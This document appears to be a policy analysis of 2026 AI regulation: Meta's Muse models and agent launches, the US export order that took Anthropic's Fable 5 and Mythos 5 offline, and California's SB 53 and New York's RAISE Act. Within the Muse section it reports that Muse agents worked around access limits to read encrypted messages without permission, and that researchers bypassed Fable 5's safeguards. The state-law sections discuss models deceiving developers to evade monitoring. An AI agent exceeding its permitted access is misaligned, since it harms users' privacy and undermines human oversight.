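By then Meta had largely moved away from open weights. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models from an AI unit that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had rebuilt. Meta did not publish the weights of its flagship, but it published those of a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model that it had distilled, or trained to imitate a larger one. Muse Spark 1.3 followed in September and Muse Wonder, the most capable of the family, on 12 October. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI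 frontier* that developers can use Muse Wonder through an API and a coding tool. Meta says the model matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and on financial and legal work.

In October Meta had not said whether it would publish Muse Wonder's weights. Publishing them does not seem to change Meta's obligations under the AI Act. Constantin argues that it would, because Article 53 exempts free and open models from some of the documentation. But the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and a model about as capable as the best from OpenAI and Anthropic has almost certainly passed the threshold of 10^25 operations. Meta would also need a much freer licence than Llama's, which excluded European developers and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. The exemption could matter for the 30-billion-parameter model, if it is below the threshold and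 its licence is free enough.

While Muse Wonder is closed, Meta decides country by country who gets access, and it could obey a Commission order to withdraw the model by cutting off European accounts. If Meta published the weights, it could no longer carry out such an order. It would also place the model on the EU market on the day of the upload, unless it excluded the EU more clearly than it did with Llama 4.

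Open weights would also make the risk assessment harder. Anyone with a copy can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and Meta cannot see what people do with it or close their accounts. Meta would have to convince the AI Office that the risks were acceptable even without those controls. European companies would gain, though, because they could run a frontier model on their own machines without needing Meta's continued permission.

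Closed weights do not exempt Muse Wonder from the Act. Meta said the model would power the paid tier of its consumer agent. If Meta sells that tier in the EU, Muse Wonder has been on the EU market since December at the latest, and Meta is its provider. Meta builds both the model and the agent, so it has the duties for both. Because the whole Muse family came out after August 2025, none of its models gets the extra time that Llama 4 may have.

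### The Muse agent reaches Europe last

Meta also uses the name Muse for an AI agent that can book travel, fill in forms and buy things for its user. Meta released the agent in the United States on 8 September 2026. Kantra (2026) reported at the launch, in *Meta wants you to trust Muse, its new AI agent*, that it ran on Muse Spark. The agent asks for approval before more sensitive actions but carries out lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

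The agent launched next in Canada. By 9 November it had passed 11 million users in the two countries, Ingham (2026) reported in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*. It then reached Singapore, Mexico, Australia and other markets, and arrived in the UK on 24 November. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the EU launch on 7 December.

The UK waited 77 days and the EU 90. Britain has no AI statute and still waited almost as long, so the AI Act is a poor explanation for most of the EU's wait. Some of the delay may have had ordinary business reasons. For the British launch, Meta had partnerships with Sainsbury's, easyJet, Trainline and other companies, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). But in both places Meta was also talking to regulators about laws that are not specific to AI.

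In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, spent several weeks in talks with Meta before the launch. It wanted Meta's terms to reflect consumers' statutory rights. On launch day the CMA (2026) announced that Meta had changed its terms "to make them fairer for consumers". The CMA did not approve the product, and said it would act if it had concerns.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, had also told Meta before the launch what the law required. According to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme that lets the regulator examine the technology and users' feedback as the product develops. No British law gives the government a general power to inspect AI models, but data protection law gave the ICO enough influence to get regular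 reports on Meta's agent.

### British and American terms

A British user and an American user can thus have the same agent under different contracts. The CMA did not specify which clauses Meta had changed, so it is hard to say how much the contracts differ. In its guidance, the CMA expects an agent's terms to match how the company advertises it and not to surprise users about who is responsible when something goes wrong. The terms initially determine whether a user can claim the money back if an agent books the wrong flight, so a clause that puts all such losses on the user is a likely candidate for revision.

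Meta's general terms, which are separate from the Muse terms, show a clearer difference. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, records a 2026 update under which consumers outside the United States take disputes with Meta to their home country's courts, under that country's law. American consumers do not get this clause. It matters a good deal to British users because a right under British consumer law is much less useful if they have to argue for it in California.

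These changes are easy for Meta because it can write separate terms for each country without retraining a model or altering what the agent does. That may be why consumer law produced a quick result. It also means the CMA's success is weak evidence of whether Meta would change the model itself for one market.

### The agent in the EU

The EU launch needed no regulator's permission either. The AI Act does not require approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. *Meta Muse* (Schock, 2026) reports that in late November the Commission confirmed that Meta had announced the launch but did not approve it. On 4 December, three days before the launch, Ireland's DPC (2026) disclosed that it had been in talks in recent weeks with several global technology companies about AI agents and the training of AI models on personal data. It did not name the companies, but it supervises them for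 the whole EU, as it does Meta. The DPC had set back Meta's training plans in 2024, and it was probably again the regulator Meta had to satisfy first.

Meta's message to Europeans was mostly about privacy. Each user's agent gets its own virtual computer in the cloud, where Meta keeps the user's information and logins separate from its other services. In *Meta launches Muse in the EU*, Hutchinson (2026) doubts that such controls help people who do not understand them. One user unknowingly allowed the agent to sell things on Facebook Marketplace, and it arranged for a buyer to collect them from the user's home. Reuters had also reported in November that Muse agents had worked around technical limits to read encrypted messages in other apps, such as Signal, without explicit permission.

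If an agent did the same to a user in Berlin, two EU laws could apply. Reading private messages without permission is a matter for data protection authorities. An agent that gets around its access limits is also relevant to loss of human control, one of the Code's four risks. If Muse Spark is a model with systemic risk, the AI Office could ask Meta how it assessed that risk before the European launch. Because Meta refused the Code, it would have to defend its own method.

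## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline worldwide

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, a San Francisco company, that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreigners, so it switched both models off worldwide, including for Americans. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

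The order is the clearest case so far of a home country's decision governing a model abroad. The US issued it as a private letter to one company, and its legal basis is doubtful.

### Two versions of one model

On 9 June, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic considers the model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, for the general public, had filters that blocked many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use the model to defend computer systems.

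US officials had followed Glasswing since an earlier version of Mythos came out in April. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Some news reports identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any link. The Washington Post reported that the episode damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released.

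Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. It had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models "for any lawful purpose", because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. According to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

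### What Amazon told the government

Days after the launch, the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud. Few investors would want to trigger a ban on a product they had funded, and the evidence for Amazon's role is uneven.

Anthropic confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the finding was Amazon's, but accounts of how it reached the government rely on unnamed sources. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June, during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged Jassy to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day, adding that the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier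 models worried him. The Information and The Wall Street Journal published similar accounts. Amazon did not deny them. It told GeekWire that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. Axios counted at least five companies that raised concerns before the order, so Amazon was probably not the only source.

Jassy's call may not have caused the order. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes such assessments. But Anthropic says that researchers at the same centre tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily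 strong", which is hard to reconcile with Kessler's account.

### Friday 12 June

On the Friday after Jassy's call, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models within 90 minutes. An official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026). But a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Both accounts could be true if officials approved the model in early June and changed their minds after Amazon's report.

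Anthropic argued that other public models could produce the same results, but did not persuade the officials. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the main sentence, which required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Breaking the order could bring criminal and civil penalties.

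The export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, and any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The letter therefore restricted access by both place and nationality. Nationality is much harder to restrict by than place, since internet services routinely block whole countries. A French student in Ohio and her American roommate look the same to Anthropic, which sees two email addresses and two American bank cards. With API customers, Anthropic knows which business pays but often not who uses that business's software. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

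Both models were offline by 10 p.m., while Anthropic's older models kept working. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the shutdown the "net effect" of the order and objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow flaw.

A rule about foreigners thus took the models away from Americans too. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government intended this, and chose export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by cutting everyone off. The official who spoke to Axios gave this argument some support by saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which is a reason to keep it from everyone.

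### How the models came back

Negotiations began at once, and Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. The day before, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, for Mythos 5 only. He dropped the licence requirement for organisations on a list called Annex A, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access this way.

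The list solved the nationality problem for Mythos 5 because Anthropic only had to check which organisation a user worked for. This approach could not work for Fable 5, which had hundreds of millions of potential users and no list of partners.

Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it. In return, Anthropic had committed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Commerce can bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments or if "circumstances change". The department set no criteria for doing so and no procedure for an appeal. Spencer Fane, a law firm, represented a customer suing over the order, so it had a reason to stress these gaps, but it quotes the terms directly from the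 letter.

Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter mistakenly blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and Anthropic applied it to Fable 5 worldwide. A programmer in Lyon gets more refusals because of a negotiation between an American company and the American government. By contrast, when British officials pressed Meta over its agent, Meta changed the terms for British users and did not need to change the product.

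### A private letter and a deemed export

A regulation normally applies to everyone and comes with public notice, but BIS can also inform a single company by letter that certain exports now need a licence. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. The duty begins when the company receives the letter, which the public may never see. According to Kessler, unlike ordinary licence applications, these letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

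BIS has often used these letters to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They usually concern particular buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* explains, but Lutnick's letter covered all foreigners.

Part of that reach came from the deemed-export rule, which Lutnick applied to the use of a chatbot. If Brazos, the hypothetical Texan developer of Tern, gives controlled source code to a Canadian engineer it employs in Austin on a work visa, US law treats this as an export to Canada, even though nothing has left Texas. The rule exists because people can carry knowledge out of a country.

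### The two legal grounds

One of the two powers Lutnick cited, Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

Section 4817 also requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the government identifies such a technology. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked whether the department had followed that process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. Rep. Liccardo's office published their letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Kessler answered a month later that is-informed letters need no interagency review, but that does not explain how the department could use Section 4817 without the consultation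 and notice it requires.

The other ground was Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which implement the Act. It allows an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give that fear a factual basis.

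A rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence does not obviously justify blocking a bank in Frankfurt or a programmer in Toronto from using the models. The government could answer that a Chinese agent can open an account in Frankfurt, so it had to block everyone until Anthropic improved its safeguards. Whether that answer holds depends on how bad the flaw in the safeguards was, which the two sides disputed.

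### Why treating API access as an export was new

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might control: the weights, the model's outputs, and access to the running model. The case for control is strongest for the weights. If Brazos copies Tern's weights to servers in Dublin, it has exported its technology in the ordinary sense. The Biden administration put the weights of some models under export control in January 2025, but in May the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule.

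A customer in Paris who uses Tern through the API never receives the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

Congress seemed to share that view. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill was still pending in June. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the power it was using. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

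A better argument comes from the wording of the rules, under which a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites BIS's 2016 explanation that briefly seeing an item, or having potential access to technology, is not necessarily a release. A Fable user sees neither the weights nor the code.

The essay also considers a possible government reply, that access to a model might amount to a slow release of its technology. A foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, which engineers call distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of this. But ordinary software has a similar weakness, because a skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the deemed-export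 rule still excludes finished programs.

A narrower theory is that the rules control the model's answers. The rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this could cover an answer that helps somebody carry out a cyberattack. Most of Fable 5's answers give no such help. The letter covered the models as a whole and did not say which controlled items their answers might help to build.

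On 15 June, before the letter was public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face but doubted that it allowed a ban on all foreign access. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because American courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

### The customer that sued

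Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and an open fight with the administration could have interfered with the sale. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for drafting legal documents and managing cases, brought the legal challenge. Legion was building Fable 5 into its product and had developers working from Canada.

Legion sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. Its complaint claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion did not blame Anthropic, which it said had only obeyed the government under threat of penalties.

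The order lasted only one more week. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Legion dropped the case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, after Anthropic restored access, so no judge has decided whether remote use of a model can be an export. The next company to receive such a letter would have to argue the question from the beginning, and its case could also end without a ruling if the government again withdrew the order within weeks.

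Legion's contract did not help it either, because a promise of access from Anthropic could not override the government's order. A customer in that position can at best recover money. Spencer Fane now advises companies to specify in their contracts who bears the loss when a government removes a model and how quickly the supplier must offer a substitute.

### What happened outside the United States

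Within two days, the European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). The Commission could do little more, because its enforcement powers under the AI Act did not begin until August, and even those don't let it make a company supply a model.

British users lost access to Fable 5 on the same evening as everyone else, even though the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had helped test the model's safeguards before its launch. Dean Ball, a former adviser in the Trump administration, found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would ban the British from using America's best models.

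Some early testers kept access to Mythos Preview, an older version that Anthropic had given to roughly 200 organisations. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names two American companies, the industrial security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco. They probably kept access because Lutnick's letter named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not the Preview. But the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access, and the published accounts do not make clear why.

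ENISA, the EU agency that protects European networks, got Mythos 5 only in September. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported it on 10 September, ten weeks after the licence requirement had ended, so the June order cannot be the legal reason for the last part of the delay. Anthropic had said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the US government on expanding access to domestic and foreign partners. ENISA was apparently waiting for a decision in which the US government had a say, even though no rule then required a licence.

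### The voluntary system around the order

Ten days before the letter, on 2 June, Trump had signed an executive order meant to handle such cases through cooperation. Developers of "covered frontier models" may give the government access for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Officials choose the covered models through a classified testing process. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that a developer would normally release a model to trusted partners after the government's review and only then to the public, so the total delay can exceed 30 days.

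OpenAI's experience was closer to what the order describes. On 26 June, the day of the Mythos exemption, OpenAI confirmed that, at the government's request, it would release its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. It called this a "short-term step". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the request as pressure and the partners as vetted by the government. No export order applied to OpenAI, but customers outside this group had to wait, in both Europe and the United States.

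| Federal measure, 2026 | What it asks of developers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Give the government up to 30 days with a model before release | Voluntary |
| Letter to Anthropic, 12 June | Get a licence before any foreigner uses two named models | Binding, with criminal penalties; withdrawn on 30 June |
| Request to OpenAI, June | Release GPT-5.6 to selected partners first | None |
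| Framework for covered models, August | Not published | Voluntary, according to the government |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Set up safety teams and hire outside auditors | Voluntary |

The administration reportedly finished the framework for the June order in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still refusing to release information about it in early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Foreign customers and regulators therefore cannot look up which models count as covered or what the government tests for.

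The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September. The White House set deadlines for these commitments on 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

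Meta's inclusion on that list is surprising because it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. The two promises differ, since the Code's outside evaluators test models and an auditor of a company's internal controls need not. But Meta has now accepted outside scrutiny in Washington, under an agreement that carries no fines.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The administration says it does not license AI models. The June order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Lutnick's letter formally concerned exports, and he withdrew it. Anthropic had put Fable 5 on sale without a permit, and no published rule requires one for the next model.

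Critics reply that a company can need permission in practice even when the law doesn't require it. Spencer Fane argues that the threat of another letter makes the voluntary review compulsory, and the Center for American Progress calls the August framework "voluntary" in name only. Transformer calls the result the worst kind of licensing, because the government acted after release and without any published threshold for danger.

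Kessler's testimony supports the critics. Asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that any developer tempted to skip the June order's process now knew about them. He was describing a penalty for not volunteering. OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the Anthropic letter is also consistent with the critics' view, although the company may have had other reasons to want good relations with the government.

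The threat is limited because it depends on a legal theory that no court has tested, and a developer with the money and patience to sue might defeat it. The government also took a risk, since 18 days without Fable 5 could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

Some critics thought the government chose Anthropic as revenge for the Pentagon dispute. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose them on other models with similar abilities. Its request to OpenAI in the same month suggests that officials were also worried about hacking ability in general. But the government only asked OpenAI to delay, and OpenAI agreed. Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties after, by the government's account, it refused a request to withdraw its model.

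Anthropic does not oppose licensing itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written earlier in June that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism. Under such a law, a developer would know the tests in advance and could appeal. Foreign users might still lose a model overnight, because the US government would make the decision.

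## California and New York

The United States has no federal AI statute, so the published, binding safety rules for American developers come from states, mainly California and New York. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect a year later.

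New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that it adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

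### What the two laws require

GovBuddy's *SB 53* and the New York State Legislature's amending bill give the full texts, which share most of their wording.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 training operations | Same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates | Same |
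| Link to the state | None stated | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement at least every two years, and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing statement |

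The count of operations includes any later training by the developer. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold. A developer that intends to exceed the threshold is covered once it starts training.

Both laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control.

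Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does in that case, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

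In both states, a company chooses its own safety standard, and the state can penalise it for not meeting that standard. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and therefore violating SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026). A company can also loosen its legal duties by rewriting its safety framework, as long as it publishes the changes.

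### Three developers and no office

SB 53 has no clause on territory. It defines a frontier developer as any person who has trained or started to train a frontier model, without specifying where. An older California law on training data covers systems available "to Californians", but the legislature did not use that wording in SB 53. California courts presume that a state statute governs only conduct inside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to reach further, so a court would probably require some link to California. No court has yet decided which links are enough.

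New York's law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Deploying means making a model available to a third party, so one paying customer in Buffalo seems to be enough for the law to apply. Neither New York's law nor California's requires the developer to have an office, a server or an employee in the state.

Take three developers that all pass the computation and revenue thresholds.

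California's SB 53 covers everything a San Francisco company does with its frontier models, including those it never releases. New York's RAISE Act covers each of the company's models that New Yorkers can use. It doesn't cover an unreleased model if all the work on it happens outside New York, but it arguably does if an engineer helps train the model from Brooklyn, because the company has then developed it partly in New York.

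SB 53 very probably applies to a Paris developer that sells API access to Californians. The developer has to publish its report on the model before or at release, and California courts can usually hear a case about a foreign company's sales in the state. It is much less certain that the developer must also send California its assessments of models that only its Paris engineers use. Unlike the EU and South Korea, California does not make a foreign developer name a local representative. The state would have to sue, and might then have to collect the penalty in France. Because the penalty is at most $1 million, this may not be worth the effort. If the developer also sells in New York, it must file a disclosure statement there that names its contact people.

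If a Beijing company publishes a model's weights online and people in California and New York can download them, the upload fits the wording of both states' laws, which define deploying to include making a model available for copying. New York's law reaches further, because a model that a Manhattan bank runs on its own machines is "operating" in the state even if the developer has never dealt with anyone there. The company could reply that it did not aim a worldwide upload at either state, and American courts often accept that a website's availability in their state does not give them authority over its owner. If the company has no American assets, a judgment against it would be hard to collect.

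No one in California is likely to be responsible for the Beijing model in its developer's place. A Californian start-up that retrains the model with 10^24 operations is not a frontier developer, because it has not itself used 10^26. Under the EU's guidelines, however, a company that builds a model into a European product can become the model's provider if the developer has excluded the EU.

### How ownership makes a small lab large

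The revenue test adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner.

Suppose a lab called Pellam has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and had $200 million in revenue last year. A retail group with $6 billion in revenue owns all of it. Their combined revenue of $6.2 billion is more than twelve times the threshold, so Pellam is a large frontier developer. It must have a safety framework and regularly send California summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. The retailer's sales count even though its shops have nothing to do with AI, and they would count equally if every shop were in Seoul.

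Now suppose the retailer had sold 70 percent of Pellam two years earlier to investors who act independently, keeping 30 percent and one of seven board seats. If that gives the retailer no control, its revenue no longer counts toward the total. Pellam's own revenue of $200 million is $300 million below the threshold, although its model and staff are the same and the retailer is still its largest shareholder.

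Pellam would still have to publish a basic report at release, report incidents within 15 days and avoid misleading statements. But the penalty clauses of both laws apply only to large frontier developers, so neither sets a fine if Pellam ignores those duties. California might be able to use its general law on unfair business practices instead, since SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place.

SB 53 does not set an ownership percentage for control. California's Corporations Code generally defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, which a 30 percent owner could have if it appointed most of the board or if the other shareholders never voted. It is less clear whether a veto over Pellam's budget would count. SB 53 also does not settle whether, if the retailer sells its majority in July, its revenue for that year counts towards Pellam's status in the next.

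New York also requires a large, privately held developer to list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the previous five years. If Brazos, the Texan developer of Tern, is large and privately held, it has to name the Gulf fund that owns 9 percent of it. The fund's revenue does not count toward whether Brazos is large, because the fund does not control Brazos. Once Brazos sells shares to the public, the disclosure threshold rises to 50 percent and Brazos can leave the fund off the list. Pellam has a 30 percent shareholder but would file nothing, because it is a small developer.

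### Incident reports and internal models

Europe's Code of Practice sets the reporting deadline by type of harm, allowing ten days for a death, for example, and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California allows 15 days for any critical safety incident, and New York allows 72 hours from when the developer reasonably believes one has happened. Both states require a developer to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

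The definitions of a reportable incident matter more than the deadlines. If thieves copied Tern's weights and nobody was hurt, Brazos would have to report the theft in Europe, where the Commission counts it as a serious incident. California and New York count weight theft or loss of control of a model only if it leads to death or bodily injury. They also count a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

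California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are clearer than the AI Act about models used only inside the company, because lawyers still dispute the AI Act's coverage of in-house use. Both state laws require a large developer's framework to address risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York.

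The summaries are confidential, and neither law lets the office that receives them stop a company from using a model. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers because it can have a model withdrawn from the European market, but its authority over unreleased models is less certain.

Companies have wanted to satisfy several regimes with the same work. In August 2025, before SB 53 passed, OpenAI (2025) urged California to count the EU Code and companies' testing agreements with the US government toward compliance with state rules. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal rule in place of the state's, but only for incident reports and only if the federal rule is at least as strict. The law has no similar provision for the EU Code.

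### A state's power over conduct elsewhere

The dormant Commerce Clause may limit California's power to make Brazos report on what its engineers do in Texas. Courts infer this limit on state laws from the US Constitution, which gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Under it, a state may not favour its own businesses over those of other states. Companies have also argued that it bars state laws whose practical effect is to control business elsewhere.

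The Supreme Court rejected that broader rule in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Californians buy about 13 percent of the country's pork, and almost all of it comes from other states, so the law mainly changed farming outside California. The Court upheld it 5–4. The dissenters agreed that effects in other states do not by themselves make a law invalid, but they thought the producers had shown a heavy enough burden to let their case continue.

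After *Ross*, the duty to publish a report when releasing a model to Californians looks safe from a dormant Commerce Clause challenge. It applies equally to Californian and outside developers and, like the pork rule, covers a product offered in the state. A company could still argue that the burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds the local benefit, but publishing safety documents costs very little for a company with $500 million in revenue.

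The quarterly summaries are more open to legal challenge. From April to September no Californian can use Tern, and all the work on it happens in Texas. In *Ross* the Court distinguished an older case about an Illinois law that directly regulated deals with no connection to Illinois, and requiring a summary of Brazos's internal risks during those months would come close to what that law did. California's best answer is that a model that escapes in Texas can attack computers in Los Angeles. New York's lawmakers mostly avoided the problem by requiring a link to the state for each model.

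In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Second World War, because it interfered with agreements the president had made with foreign governments. If a president agreed with China or the EU on how to oversee frontier models, the Beijing and Paris developers could also use that case against SB 53.

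### Washington's attempts to override the states

Congress can settle the matter at any time, because a valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, a conflicting state law. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, and supporters failed to revive it through the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In it he also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration found too onerous. The order cannot repeal a state statute.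 It lists unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce as one ground for the court challenges, but that became harder to argue after *Ross*. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a federal framework that would override state rules on how companies develop AI.

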